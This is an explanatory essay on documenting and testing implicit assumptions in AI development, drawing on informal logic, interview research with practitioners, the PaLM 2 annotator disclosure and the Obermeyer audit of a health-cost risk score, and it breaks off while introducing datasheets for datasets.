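# Documenting and scrutinising implicit assumptions in AI development

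## What an implicit assumption is and where AI development relies on them

An implicit assumption is a premise that someone relies on without stating it where a critic could find it. Most AI systems today are built with machine learning, in which developers gather examples and a training program adjusts a model until its outputs fit them. Developers make implicit assumptions at every stage. For example, they may assume that the text they gathered fairly represents the people who will use the model, or that a high score on a law exam indicates legal skill.

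Since about 2018, researchers have proposed standard documents to make such assumptions explicit, including datasheets for training data and model cards for finished models. The usefulness of these documents depends partly on what a team does after it notices an assumption. The team can declare the assumption by simply stating it, justify it by giving reasons, or test it against evidence that could show it false. A team can do any of these without the others, and may declare an assumption for years without testing it.

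### Premises and targets

Informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies arguments in ordinary language, uses the word "assumption" more narrowly than everyday speech, where it can mean anything from a guess to a prejudice. *The Concept of an Argument*, by the philosopher David Hitchcock, defines a simple argument as one or more reasons, a "target" that the reasons bear on, and an indication of whether they count for or against it. The target need not be a statement of fact. In one of Hitchcock's examples, the reason is a forecast of thundershowers and the target is a proposal to cancel a picnic. This definition suits AI development, where the target is often a decision, such as dropping a source of data or releasing a model.

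An assumption is a premise that someone relies on to support a target, such as a conclusion or a decision. It is load-bearing if the target would change were the premise false. Naming the target makes the question "what are you assuming?" much easier to answer, because most of what a person takes for granted is irrelevant to a given decision.

Robert Ennis distinguished used assumptions from needed ones in a 1982 paper on identifying implicit assumptions, and *What is an Assumption?* (Delin, Chittleborough and Delin, 1994) takes up the distinction. A used assumption is one a person relied on in forming an argument, while a needed assumption is one an analyst judges the argument to require if it is to be sound. If a developer drops a web forum from the training data because it is full of abuse, the developer probably used the premise that a model would pick up the abuse. A critic might add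 that the decision also needs the premise that no group of speakers writes mainly on that forum, which the developer may never have considered. Establishing that an assumption was used requires evidence about the person, whereas the argument alone is enough to establish that one is needed.

Plumer (2016), in *Presumptions, Assumptions, and Presuppositions of Ordinary Arguments*, tests whether an argument needs an assumption by granting that the rest of the argument is fully convincing. If the assumption could still be false, the argument does not need it. For example, someone might argue that a model can advise clients because it scored well on a law exam. If that inference is good, whatever earns marks in the exam must carry over to advising clients, so the argument needs that assumption. It does not need the assumption that the exam is the hardest of its kind, because the inference could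 be good even if a harder exam exists.

Applying the test still takes judgement. Trudy Govier, in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, points out that anyone can close the gap in any argument by adding "if these premises are true, then so is the conclusion", which merely repeats the argument. More general premises are more informative, but they may attribute sweeping claims to the arguer that he or she never made. Hitchcock, in *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, notes that people who argue in the ordinary, logically incomplete way are not aware of having left a premise out. So a critic who lists the assumptions behind somebody's decision is partly constructing them.

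Used assumptions are also hard to notice because, as Delin and colleagues argue, an assumption is usually the absence of a thought. Someone boiling an egg does not think "the stove will not catch fire"; the possibility doesn't come up. In an informal experiment in 1967, one of them asked two groups of 15 students to join nine dots, arranged in a square, with four straight lines and without lifting the pen. Most people assume at first that the lines must stay inside the square. After a minute the experimenter told one group that a false assumption was blocking them, but the two groups took almost exactly the same time on average. A later experiment, with seven puzzles and a warning in advance, found no benefit either. These are small studies of puzzles rather than engineering, but they are a reason to doubt that a form with a box marked "assumptions" will help much by itself.

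### Requirements, limitations, biases and design choices

Several things in AI development resemble assumptions, and one example helps tell them apart. Suppose a company hires all its raters, the people who judge a chatbot's answers, in one country and then sells the chatbot in forty.

Hiring in one country is a design choice. The assumption is the premise that makes this choice look reasonable, namely that raters there judge answers much as users elsewhere would. The company may also have a requirement that users in all forty countries find the answers acceptable. A requirement is something the system has to achieve, and it still applies if the assumption is false, although the company will then probably fail to meet it. If the company writes in its documentation that the raters may not resemble the users, it has stated a limitation and in effect conceded that the assumption might be false.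 If the finished chatbot systematically favours the manners of the raters' country, it has a bias. A false assumption can cause a bias, but so can a programming error unrelated to any belief about raters.

*An Exploratory Study on Automatic Identification of Assumptions* (Yang, Liang and Ma, 2024) cites the observation that one person's assumption can be another person's design decision. It also uses a narrower definition, common in software engineering, on which an assumption is development knowledge "taken for granted or accepted as true without evidence". On the premise-and-target definition, an assumption supported by evidence is still an assumption, only a better-supported one. This is useful because otherwise a team could remove an assumption from its list by finding one favourable data point.

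### From collecting data to release

Developers train large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, on text taken mostly from the web, and they have to decide what to leave out. In *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, a study based on interviews with machine-learning practitioners, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) paraphrase Meta's account of how it excluded certain sites known to hold a lot of personal information about private individuals when it built Llama 2, a model released in 2023. If the goal is a dataset with little private information, that decision depends on the assumption that such information is mostly on sites known for it.

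The next stage is labelling, in which developers pay people, usually called annotators, to attach judgements to text, such as whether an answer is harmful or which of two answers is better. The team behind Aya, a multilingual model, recruited annotators based on their self-reported command of a language and had them compare and rate answers. *Aya Model* (2024) says the team does not believe the annotators' social characteristics had any impact on the data. This assumption is stated openly, but the support for it is thin. The team mentions that it kept reminding annotators how important the work was, but it did not formally ask about their backgrounds, so it had little to check the belief against.

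During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit the data. The assumptions at this step are often mundane ones about whether software components are compatible. Yang and colleagues describe developers who assumed that version 2.2.2 of Keras, a library for building models, would run with version 1.3 of TensorFlow, the framework underneath it. The newer Keras passed TensorFlow a setting under a name that the older version did not recognise, and systems failed. An earlier study by the same group found 3,084 assumptions in the code comments of nine such frameworks, 1,460 of them in TensorFlow. That count excludes an unknown number of assumptions that programmers never wrote down.

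Developers then usually refine the model with human feedback. In a common version, people choose between pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and its scores guide further training of the main model. For PLLuM, a family of Polish models, about 40 per cent of the people who supplied judgements were researchers and trained specialists from the project, according to *PLLuM* (2025). Anyone who uses these judgements to make a model that Polish speakers will like is assuming that project insiders and contractors want roughly what those speakers want. The PLLuM team put considerable effort into recruiting and training annotators so that they would agree with one another, and it links this agreement to quality. Agreement is evidence that the annotators are consistent, but they could still share preferences that few users have.

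Then the developers test the model, often on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They typically assume that a test measures the same thing in a model as in a person. An AI ethicist whom Mothilal and colleagues interviewed cited the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. A good LSAT result shows that a model can produce outputs resembling correct answers, which the ethicist thought was valuable, but it doesn't by itself show that the model understands the material or can solve legal problems.

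The last stage is the decision to release a model. In the same Llama 2 passage, Meta said that sharing its models broadly would reduce the need for others to train similar ones. This forecast about other organisations is fairly testable, since one could count how many later trained similar models anyway.

### How practitioners handle assumptions

Mothilal and colleagues studied what people who build these systems do with premises like these. They advertised in online AI communities, picked 22 of the 52 people who responded, and interviewed each for about an hour. Most of the participants were engineers, data scientists or managers. In the second part of the interview, they read passages from the reports on three language models and discussed the assumptions they saw.

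The sample is small and was not meant to be representative. Eighteen of the 22 interviewees were in the Global North and 16 were men. As the researchers concede, agreeing to an interview about assumptions may also make people sound more conscientious about them than they are. The researchers selected passages from much longer documents, choosing those they thought would provoke a rich response. They describe themes and give few counts. The study is therefore decent evidence that certain habits exist but poor evidence of how common they are.

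Some participants treated assumptions as axioms that stand outside the work and make it possible. One developer's most basic assumption was that "human behavior can be modeled with numbers", since otherwise there would be no work to do. People on a project have little reason to examine such a premise, and its target often goes unstated. Such an assumption could also be relabelled as a requirement once a person or team with authority vouched for it, or as a limitation when practical constraints got in the way of examining it.

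Other participants saw assumptions as part of the workflow, tied to data quality, model specification or a business goal. A machine-learning scientist described treating an empty field in the data as simply empty, and admitted that the team lacked the "bandwidth" to check everything. An assumption like this is at least clear enough for a critic to question. A blank might mean that someone declined to answer, for example, which can be informative. But the work cannot continue without some such assumption, so everyone has a motive to rationalise it.

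Developers tended to examine their assumptions late. A technical lead said the team takes some things for granted, builds the model, and goes back to check when the results are surprisingly good. The team then suspects data leakage, where the training data contain information that gives away the answer and will be missing in real use. Another participant called this attitude "innocent until proven guilty". Checking after surprisingly good results is a sensible way to catch leakage, but as a general policy it misses false assumptions that produce the expected result.

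Practitioners recorded assumptions informally. Some had a separate section for them in a product document, others put them in change logs, and a couple mentioned dedicated "assumptions trackers". One technical lead would rewrite an assumption several times until it was short and clear, then later forget what it was about. This is roughly what you would expect if people write down the premise and leave out the target. Readers are also selective. One lead data scientist, who goes straight to technical documentation and benchmarks, regarded system cards, the long safety-centred reports that developers publish with major models, as "terms and conditions".

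In the study, a "circle of ambiguity" occurs when people make an assumption to settle one uncertainty and thereby create another. One machine-learning scientist worked with models that produced confidence scores. The scientist knew that 0.97 wasn't meaningfully higher than 0.95, but colleagues without technical training would naturally think it was, so the scientist reported "high", "medium" and "low" instead. This removed the false precision, but it works only if readers agree on what "high" means, and people with different attitudes to risk may not.

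In Hitchcock's account of complex arguments, the reason in one argument can be the target of another, whose reasons can be targets in turn, with no limit on the depth. In the scientist's case, "the readers will understand the score" supports the decision to publish it, but also needs support from a premise about what readers take "high" to mean. This unlimited depth leads to the objection that a demand to justify every assumption can never be met. In practice people stop somewhere, and the problem in the interviews was more that nobody had recorded where they stopped or why. A designer described a risk questionnaire that let teams proceed with a very dangerous system as long as they wrote a plan for mitigating the risks. The procedure depended entirely on the premise that teams would carry out their plans.

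### The PaLM 2 annotators

The study's most detailed example is a one-word answer in the technical report on PaLM 2, a language model that Google released in 2023. In the report, the developers answered questions about their annotators, using a documentation framework called *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022). They answered "No" when asked whether there were "certain annotator perspectives or subgroups whose participation was prioritized" and, if so, how the developers had sought them out.

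Mothilal and colleagues take the target to be inclusive hiring of annotators. They then ask what someone would have to assume for "No" to serve that target, and draw out three premises, all of them implicit:

- Equal representation is the default state of the world, so there is no need to prioritise any group. This concerns what inclusion means.
- Of the available actions, which include raising or lowering a group's share, doing nothing is the most appropriate.
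- When nobody explicitly prioritises a group, hiring is inclusive. This concerns whether doing nothing achieves the target.

They add that the belief about equal representation could explain why the belief about the result seems plausible. If the pool of available annotators is already balanced, leaving recruitment alone will produce a balanced set.

This is a good exercise that draws a surprising amount from one word, but the premises are the analysts', and the developers' answer does not show that the developers held any of them. They may have been aiming for inclusive hiring or fast hiring, or simply reporting a fact. In Ennis's terms, the three premises are candidates for needed assumptions, but only given the target that the analysts supplied.

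Even given that target, Plumer's test gives different results for the three claims. The claim about the world is stronger than the argument needs, because hiring could turn out inclusive in a very unequal world as long as the recruiters drew on a mixed enough pool. The claim that doing nothing was the most appropriate action bears on whether Google chose well, but the hiring could have been inclusive even if a better option existed. The claim that unprioritised hiring is inclusive just restates the step from the answer to the target, an addition of the sort Govier considers redundant. Stating it is still useful here because the one-word answer hides that step, and readers can ask for evidence once it is written out.

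The obvious evidence would be a comparison of the annotators with the intended users. *LaMDA* (2022), the paper on an earlier Google dialogue model, takes a first step by reporting survey data on its raters, and it acknowledges as a limitation that they might not fully reflect the user base. People aged 25 to 34 were over-represented, which the paper says was to be expected given how the raters were recruited. The same can't be assumed of PaLM 2, whose annotators may have come from elsewhere, but the survey shows that ordinary recruitment can produce a skewed pool and that a team can find this out with a few questions.

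The wording of the question also matters. *CrowdWorkSheets* asks "Are there certain perspectives that should be privileged?" and reminds readers that annotators "are not interchangeable". The question in the PaLM 2 version is about what the developers did. They can answer that fully with "no", but answering "no" to the original question would state a judgement about whose views ought to count, and invite readers to ask for reasons.

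Choosing raters who know a culture first-hand also relies on assumptions. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark for AI risks across languages and cultures, chose raters with lived experience of each target locale and had three of them rate every response. For India it recruited 12 people, four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English, with equal numbers of women and men in every group. All the Tamil and Hindi raters identified as Hindu, although both languages have many Muslim speakers. Using these ratings to judge what is acceptable to Tamil speakers therefore assumes that four Hindu raters from Tamil Nadu represent the rest well enough.

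## The case for stating and justifying assumptions, and the objections to it

Writing down assumptions like these takes time, and a team could reasonably ask what it gets in return. The usual answer comes from the philosophy of science and goes roughly like this:

1. Data support a conclusion only together with further premises.
2. Premises that nobody states tend to escape criticism.
3. Critics who start from a different standpoint find errors that the authors miss.
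4. Once someone has stated a premise, people can vary it and see how far the conclusion depends on it.
5. What a team gains from doing this exceeds what it costs.

If all of this is true, developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their conclusions and decisions. The claim about data is nearly a matter of logic. Most of the disagreement concerns the claims about criticism and cost, which depend on how people behave.

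### From evidence to criticism

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. To derive a prediction from a hypothesis, a physicist has to combine it with auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work as intended. If the prediction turns out false, either the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point in 1951 to all of a person's beliefs. The case for stating assumptions needs only the weaker claim that anyone who treats a result as evidence also relies on assumptions.

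The philosopher of science Helen Longino calls these extra premises background assumptions. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she discusses the chipped stones that archaeologists find at early human sites. Researchers who assume that men's hunting drove human evolution interpret the stones as hunting tools, while those who assume that women's gathering drove it interpret them as tools for digging up and preparing plants. Both groups may be careful, and neither will find a mistake by examining the stones more closely.

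Longino concludes that science is objective to the extent that a community exposes its background assumptions to "transformative criticism", meaning criticism that can change what the community accepts, so individual care is not enough. Such criticism requires places to publish it, shared standards, people who revise their views in response, and roughly equal intellectual standing for the critics. Writing an assumption down gives critics something to examine, but it doesn't create these conditions.

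Unstated premises are hardest to criticise when everyone in an organisation shares them. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), James Dewar explains a method he helped develop at the American research institute RAND, and describes a manufacturing company whose plans seemed to assume that the economy would keep booming. When consultants pointed this out in late 2000, the head of planning was taken aback. The market turned before the company had finished thinking about a downturn. Dewar recommends showing outsiders a list of assumptions with the caveat that these are all the planners could think of, because a newcomer will often add one that had seemed too obvious to write down. This evidence comes from someone promoting the method, but the mechanism is plausible. It works only if the newcomer doesn't share the missing assumption.

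Varying a premise is useful even when nobody has challenged it or knows whether it is true. A team replaces the premise with a rival one and repeats the analysis. The team can stop arguing about the premise if the conclusion stays the same, but if the conclusion changes, it depends on the premise, and the team knows to focus its effort there.

The gain from stating an assumption can't exceed the cost in every case. Suppose an assumption has probability p of being false, acting on it while it is false would cost L, and stating it raises by q the chance that somebody corrects it in time. Stating it is worthwhile if p × q × L is greater than the cost of doing so. If p is 10%, L is $1 million and q is five percentage points, the expected gain is $5,000, which would pay for a few days' work on one assumption but not on a thousand trivial ones.

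The least certain quantity in this sum is q. In Delin and colleagues' puzzle experiments, warning people that they were making a false assumption didn't help them find it, which suggests that q is small when authors fill in a form alone. It should be larger when informed outsiders read the form. Incentives are also a problem, because the developer pays for the documentation while users and other people bear much of L. A company could therefore rationally decide to write down less than would be best for everyone.

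### How much evidence is enough

Richard Rudner gave a separate argument for disclosure in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner contrasted the claim that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Most people would demand much stronger evidence about the drug. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

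Suppose a developer thinks, given the test results, that a model is safe with probability s. Releasing an unsafe model would cause a loss of a, and holding back a safe one would cause a loss of b. Release has the lower expected loss when (1 − s) × a is less than s × b, or when s is greater than a / (a + b). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should release when s is above 50 per cent. If releasing an unsafe model is 99 times worse, the threshold is 99 per cent. Two developers who agree on the facts and put s at 90 per cent can therefore make opposite decisions because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

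Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can avoid such judgements by reporting probabilities and leaving decisions to others. This works up to a point, and a developer who publishes s as well as the decision is more helpful than one who publishes only the decision. But Rudner had already observed that settling on a probability itself means accepting a claim on imperfect evidence. Heather Douglas added in 2000 that similar choices come up much earlier in research. In studies of the chemical dioxin, pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed tumours, and someone had to decide how to count the borderline ones. Counting more of them as tumours raises the risk of a false alarm, and counting fewer raises the risk of missing a danger. Readers who see only the final count can't tell which risk the researchers preferred.

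In later work, Douglas proposed that scientists disclose their values so that citizens can trust those whose values resemble their own. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, objects that this works only for values the public can recognise, and that experts who hold subtler ones will feel pressure to simplify them. That seems right, but a judgement about how much worse one error is than another is among the easier values to state. A developer could say how many safe requests it is willing to refuse to block one dangerous one, and people with no technical training could sensibly argue about the number.

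### The health-cost proxy

One historical case is detailed enough to test the argument. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software was a conventional risk predictor, unlike today's chatbots, and the audit used patient records from 2013 to 2015. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

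The care programmes gave patients with complex needs more attention from nurses and extra appointments. Places were scarce, so the software ranked patients using the previous year's insurance claims. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score automatically qualified for consideration, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who could enrol them. The developers trained the software to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year. Choosing patients by this score therefore meant assuming that cost is a good proxy for need and that the patients in greatest need will benefit most.

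The auditors compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of the software's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. The software did not use race as an input. To estimate the effect on enrolment, the auditors simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

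The software was nonetheless good at predicting costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so by this measure it treated the groups alike. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including poorer access to care, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, predicting costs more accurately could not have solved the problem.

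The auditors then varied the premise. They trained three new models in the same way but had each predict a different outcome, known as the label, and looked at the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| What the model predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
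| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models concentrate costs and illness in the top group to a broadly similar degree, so someone looking only at overall performance could defend any of them. But the choice of label substantially changes who gets help, since the Black share of that group nearly doubles between the first row and the last.

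### Declaring, justifying or testing

The industry was open about predicting cost, so this was not a hidden assumption that the audit exposed. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost, and academic articles described similar tools. But the audit contains no sign that anyone had stated the narrower premise that a given cost indicates the same need in a Black patient as in a White one. Stating that premise would have been more useful than stating that the algorithms predicted cost, because it identifies the comparison that somebody ought to make.

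There were also reasons to use cost as a proxy for need. The programmes were meant partly to save money, sick people cost more on average, and insurance claims record costs well. These are decent reasons to think that cost tracks need across the whole population, but they don't show that it does so equally in each group. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on others with the same needs, and anyone who considered race when justifying the proxy would have come across that research.

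The missing test was a comparison of the scores with patients' actual health, separately by race. Checking the predictions against real costs would have shown that they were accurate about costs, but not whether cost was a good proxy for health. The manufacturer evidently had the data to compare scores with health. After the auditors contacted it, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

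So the main fault was a failure to test, and a weak justification probably helped that failure persist. Declaring the label achieved little, since people in the field had done so for years without noticing the problem. This counts against the simplest case for documentation, which holds that stating an assumption is most of what is needed. It supports a more demanding case, which requires the statement to include the target and the groups concerned so that a reader can tell what evidence would count against it.

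The same distinction appears in later work. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) includes the question, "Is the prediction target an appropriate proxy for patient health care outcomes or needs?" This is a good request for justification, but a team in 2015 could have answered "yes" in good faith by citing the overall correlation between cost and illness. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) describes a test instead. Its tool, AEquity, picked out the less biased label from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data. The researchers knew in advance which answer to hope for, so this isn't evidence that the tool would have uncovered an unsuspected problem, but it does suggest that the test needs little data once someone has thought of it.

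A false assumption about the label can also undermine other choices, such as which inputs to use. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) re-examines the high-needs patients and shows that when the label is a proxy, an extra input can improve the prediction of cost while making the ranking by need worse. This contradicts a common assumption among developers that extra information about each patient can only improve a prediction. A team that justified each input by how much it improved accuracy would be relying every time on the assumption that cost reflects need.

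### Where to stop

The auditors' measure of health also depends on assumptions. A count of chronic conditions leaves out undiagnosed illnesses, which may be more common among people who see doctors less. The auditors backed up the count with laboratory results, but these exist only for patients who visited a clinic to have blood taken. They also did not question the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. The objection that justification never ends therefore applies to the audit too.

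Lewis Carroll published a famous version of this regress in 1895. Achilles has two premises, A and B, from which a conclusion Z plainly follows. The Tortoise accepts A and B but won't accept Z until Achilles writes down a further premise, C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C too, but then asks for a premise D saying that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on without end.

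Most philosophers conclude that a rule of inference is something people follow when they reason, and that adding it to the premises achieves nothing. This removes one part of the regress, because nobody has to document the claim that a conclusion follows if its premises are true. Govier considered the same addition uninformative. People still have to state the assumption that cost tracks need, because it is a claim about the world and could be false.

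Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* contains a deeper version of the worry. Wittgenstein held that people can doubt some things only because they leave others undoubted, which he compared to hinges: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." The auditors could not have tested the cost proxy while also doubting that the hospital's records belonged to the right patients. But an assumption that has to stay fixed in one inquiry can be examined in another. The health-care industry had in effect taken the cost proxy for granted, and the audit tested it. The regress shows that no list of assumptions is complete and that stopping anywhere is a choice, but it doesn't show that all stopping places are equally good.

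A team therefore needs a way to choose among its assumptions. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in an earlier report also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, described a method RAND had developed for the US Army. They call an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in an organisation's plans, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. In one draft of future Army doctrine they found 23 assumptions, eight of them implicit. One was that American long-range weapons would be effective, and the doctrine would have been in serious trouble if they were not. Another was that the Army would fight alongside other nations. The Army had spent a great deal preparing for this, but its plans would not have changed if it had to fight alone, so the assumption wasn't important by the report's definition.

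In the 2002 book, "load-bearing" replaces "important", and Dewar explains the rest of the method with a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio. The planner assumes that the sun will rise, that the car will start, that it won't rain and that the guest likes seafood. Only some of these are both load-bearing and vulnerable, and for each of those the planner looks for three things:

- A signpost is an event that warns of failure, such as a forecast of rain.
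- A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, such as having an unreliable car repaired.
- A hedging action prepares for its failure, such as arranging to borrow a neighbour's car.

The same questions apply to the company that hires all its raters in one country and sells its chatbot in forty. A marked difference in complaint rates between countries would be a signpost. Hiring raters elsewhere would be a shaping action, and building a chatbot that the company can adjust separately for each country would be a hedge. The company can do all of this without knowing in advance whether its raters resemble its users.

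Intelligence analysts use a related exercise called the key assumptions check, which the US government describes in *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009). They write down their current judgement and every premise it seems to rest on, stated or not. For each premise, they ask why it must be true and what conditions would make it fail, and they keep only those the judgement needs. The primer's example is the 2002 search for the Washington sniper. Many people assumed that the sniper was white, was acting alone and drove a white van, but the killers were two Black men in a blue car. The exercise fits the health-cost case better than RAND's method, which looks for assumptions that may fail in the future, because the cost proxy had been failing all along.

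The evidence that these methods work is thin. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can "prove" the value of a planning method, and propose judging it by whether planners find it useful. This is a weak test, because planners may also find an empty ritual reassuring. According to the 2002 book, a typical application turns up at least one or two implicit assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable. That is encouraging, but the claim comes from the people who ran the applications.

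Part of the regress objection also still holds. Somebody has to judge which assumptions are load-bearing, and the most dangerous ones may look like plain facts. Dewar and colleagues share this worry. They advise planners to err on the side of a long list and, if they have to cut it, to do so with the organisation's leaders or with their explicit authority, because the leaders decide which of the planners' recommendations to adopt.

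### Skill that people cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. Nguyen gives the example of a skilled paediatrician who sees at a glance that a baby is seriously ill, and cites Hubert Dreyfus's view that following explicit rules is what beginners do. An experienced engineer may similarly sense that a dataset is bad before they can explain why. If experts like these are allowed to act only on reasons they can state, they will make worse decisions.

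This is a good objection to requiring a justification for every decision, but a much weaker one to requiring tests. The paediatrician may be unable to describe the signs, but the hospital can compare the diagnoses with what happened to the babies. The hospital can also easily state the assumption it relies on, that this doctor's judgement is reliable for this kind of patient. Nguyen allows for such checks with the idea of a litmus test, an outcome by which people without the expertise can recognise success, as non-engineers can by seeing whether a bridge stays up.

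The health-care audit contains a test of this kind. Doctors saw information about each patient above the 55th percentile and could have used their own judgement to correct the software. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated choosing patients at random within each band of risk scores, the figure was 18.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9 per cent. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors may have noticed more than they could act on. Still, the assumption that clinical judgement would make up for a flawed score was mostly wrong, and the auditors could establish this without asking doctors for their reasons.

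The objection still applies where no litmus test exists. Nguyen thinks there is none in ethics and aesthetics, where recognising a good result itself takes some sensitivity. The same is probably true of some judgements about a chatbot's answers, such as whether a reply to a grieving person is tactful. For these judgements, a developer may be able to say little more than who made them and why anyone should trust that person.

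### Reasons prepared for an audience

Nguyen's main argument is about what happens to experts when non-experts assess them. It starts from Onora O'Neill's remark, in her 2002 Reith Lectures, that people who know their words will become public may "massage the truth". Nguyen thinks the damage can go further and describes three effects:

- Deception: a doctor might act on trained instinct, then invent a reason for the paperwork that fits the official criteria.
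- Limitation: the National Endowment for the Arts, an American funding agency that Congress criticised because the plays it supported did poorly at the box office, might consider only plays that will sell reasonably well, then choose among those on merit.
- Guidance: the agency might start choosing plays because they will sell.

Documentation in AI could have all three effects. A researcher who picks a dataset on a hunch may justify the choice by writing that the dataset is "widely used". After doing this a few times, the researcher may consider only widely used datasets, since they are easier to defend, and eventually believe that wide use makes a dataset good.

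Deception does less harm to the epistemic argument than one might expect. If the stated reason supports the decision, the decision is justified whatever the researcher's motive was, and if it doesn't, a critic can point this out. The record will mislead readers about which assumptions the team used, but it can still show them which ones the decision needs. Limitation and guidance do more harm because they change the decisions themselves.

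Nguyen's own remedy is to have experts answer to other experts where possible, because they are less likely to misunderstand, although Nguyen thinks some of the harm remains. Nguyen makes an exception for cases like COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developers had to choose between different conceptions of fairness, for example in deciding whether to use data on income and social status. Expertise in machine learning doesn't make anyone an expert on fairness, so Nguyen considers transparency "particularly justified" in such cases. The same reasoning applies to choosing what counts as need in health care, but not to how an engineer keeps a training run stable.

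The objection still matters for how organisations ask for justifications. Nguyen's cases mostly involve a number that outsiders can check easily but that measures the wrong thing, such as a charity's overheads. Medical cost was similarly attractive because insurers recorded it well and everybody could understand it. An organisation that accepts only quantitative justifications will tend to get convenient proxies. It would do better to accept "an experienced colleague judged this to be best" as an honest answer, and then check the colleague's results.

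Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), goes further than Nguyen and denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be transparent, open, sincere or honest. John's main example is climate science. John worries that people with an idealised picture of research may see how it really works, mistake normal practice for misconduct, and stop believing true claims. John proposes instead that scientists should avoid "wishful speaking", by analogy with wishful thinking. Bangor University's *Why being open about science can make people trust it less* presents another philosopher's argument that some forms of openness reduce trust.

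Several philosophers have replied to John. Moore (2018) compares his position with a survey published in 1961, in which about 90 per cent of doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer, partly because of unsubstantiated fears of suicide. The comparison shows that experts can misjudge what other people can cope with. Kelsall (2021), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects John's view as paternalistic. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, argues that John's case looks weak when we consider journalists, who stand between scientists and the public.

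For documentation, a narrower reply is enough. John is concerned with what lay people come to believe, whereas Longino's argument is about giving competent critics something to criticise. Even if a developer had good reason to keep an assumption out of a press release, that would not justify hiding it from auditors. Some of the critics must also be outsiders. In the health-care case, the people who knew most about risk scores shared the assumption, and it took researchers from medicine, public health and economics to show what was wrong with it.

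John does undermine one popular argument for documentation, that it will make people trust AI more. An honest account of a model's assumptions may well make people trust it less, sometimes with good reason and sometimes through misunderstanding. Either way, a developer who publishes assumptions to win trust has a motive to choose the reassuring ones.

### Seeing without being able to act

Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten limits of transparency as an ideal for holding algorithms to account. They object to the idea that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. One limit is that disclosure may have no connection to power. If a company publishes a false assumption and nobody can make the company change anything, readers may only become more cynical.

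This objection doesn't undermine the reasoning about evidence, but it seriously challenges the claim that the benefits of stating assumptions outweigh the drawbacks. If critics refute an assumption and developers keep using it, the disclosure has produced knowledge but prevented no losses. *Transparent to whom* (2018) partly answers the objection by arguing that algorithms can't be held accountable without a critical audience. It therefore matters who will read a disclosure and what they can do about it, and a disclosure published for the general public may not reach any particular audience.

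The auditors of the health-care software had its inputs and predictions, knew what it was trained to predict, and could link all this to patients' medical records. Outside researchers rarely get such access to commercial systems. The manufacturer was also willing to work with them, and together they tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess of chronic conditions among Black patients fell by 84 per cent, from 48,772 to 7,758. The patients had no part in this, and most could not have known that a score existed. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped that other companies would make similar fixes, but acknowledged that their experience might not be typical.

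## Datasheets and other records of training data

The auditors of the health-care software could compare its data with patients' medical records, but developers who download somebody else's dataset usually know much less about it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that creators publish a datasheet with every dataset, a structured set of answers about why and how they made the dataset and what others should use it for.

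Datasheets for training data are modelled on those in electronics, where manufacturers supply even the simplest component with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Real capacitors differ in various ways from the ideal device that an engineer can assume on paper, and which differences matter depends on the circuit. Similarly, a flaw in training data that is harmless in one model can ruin another.

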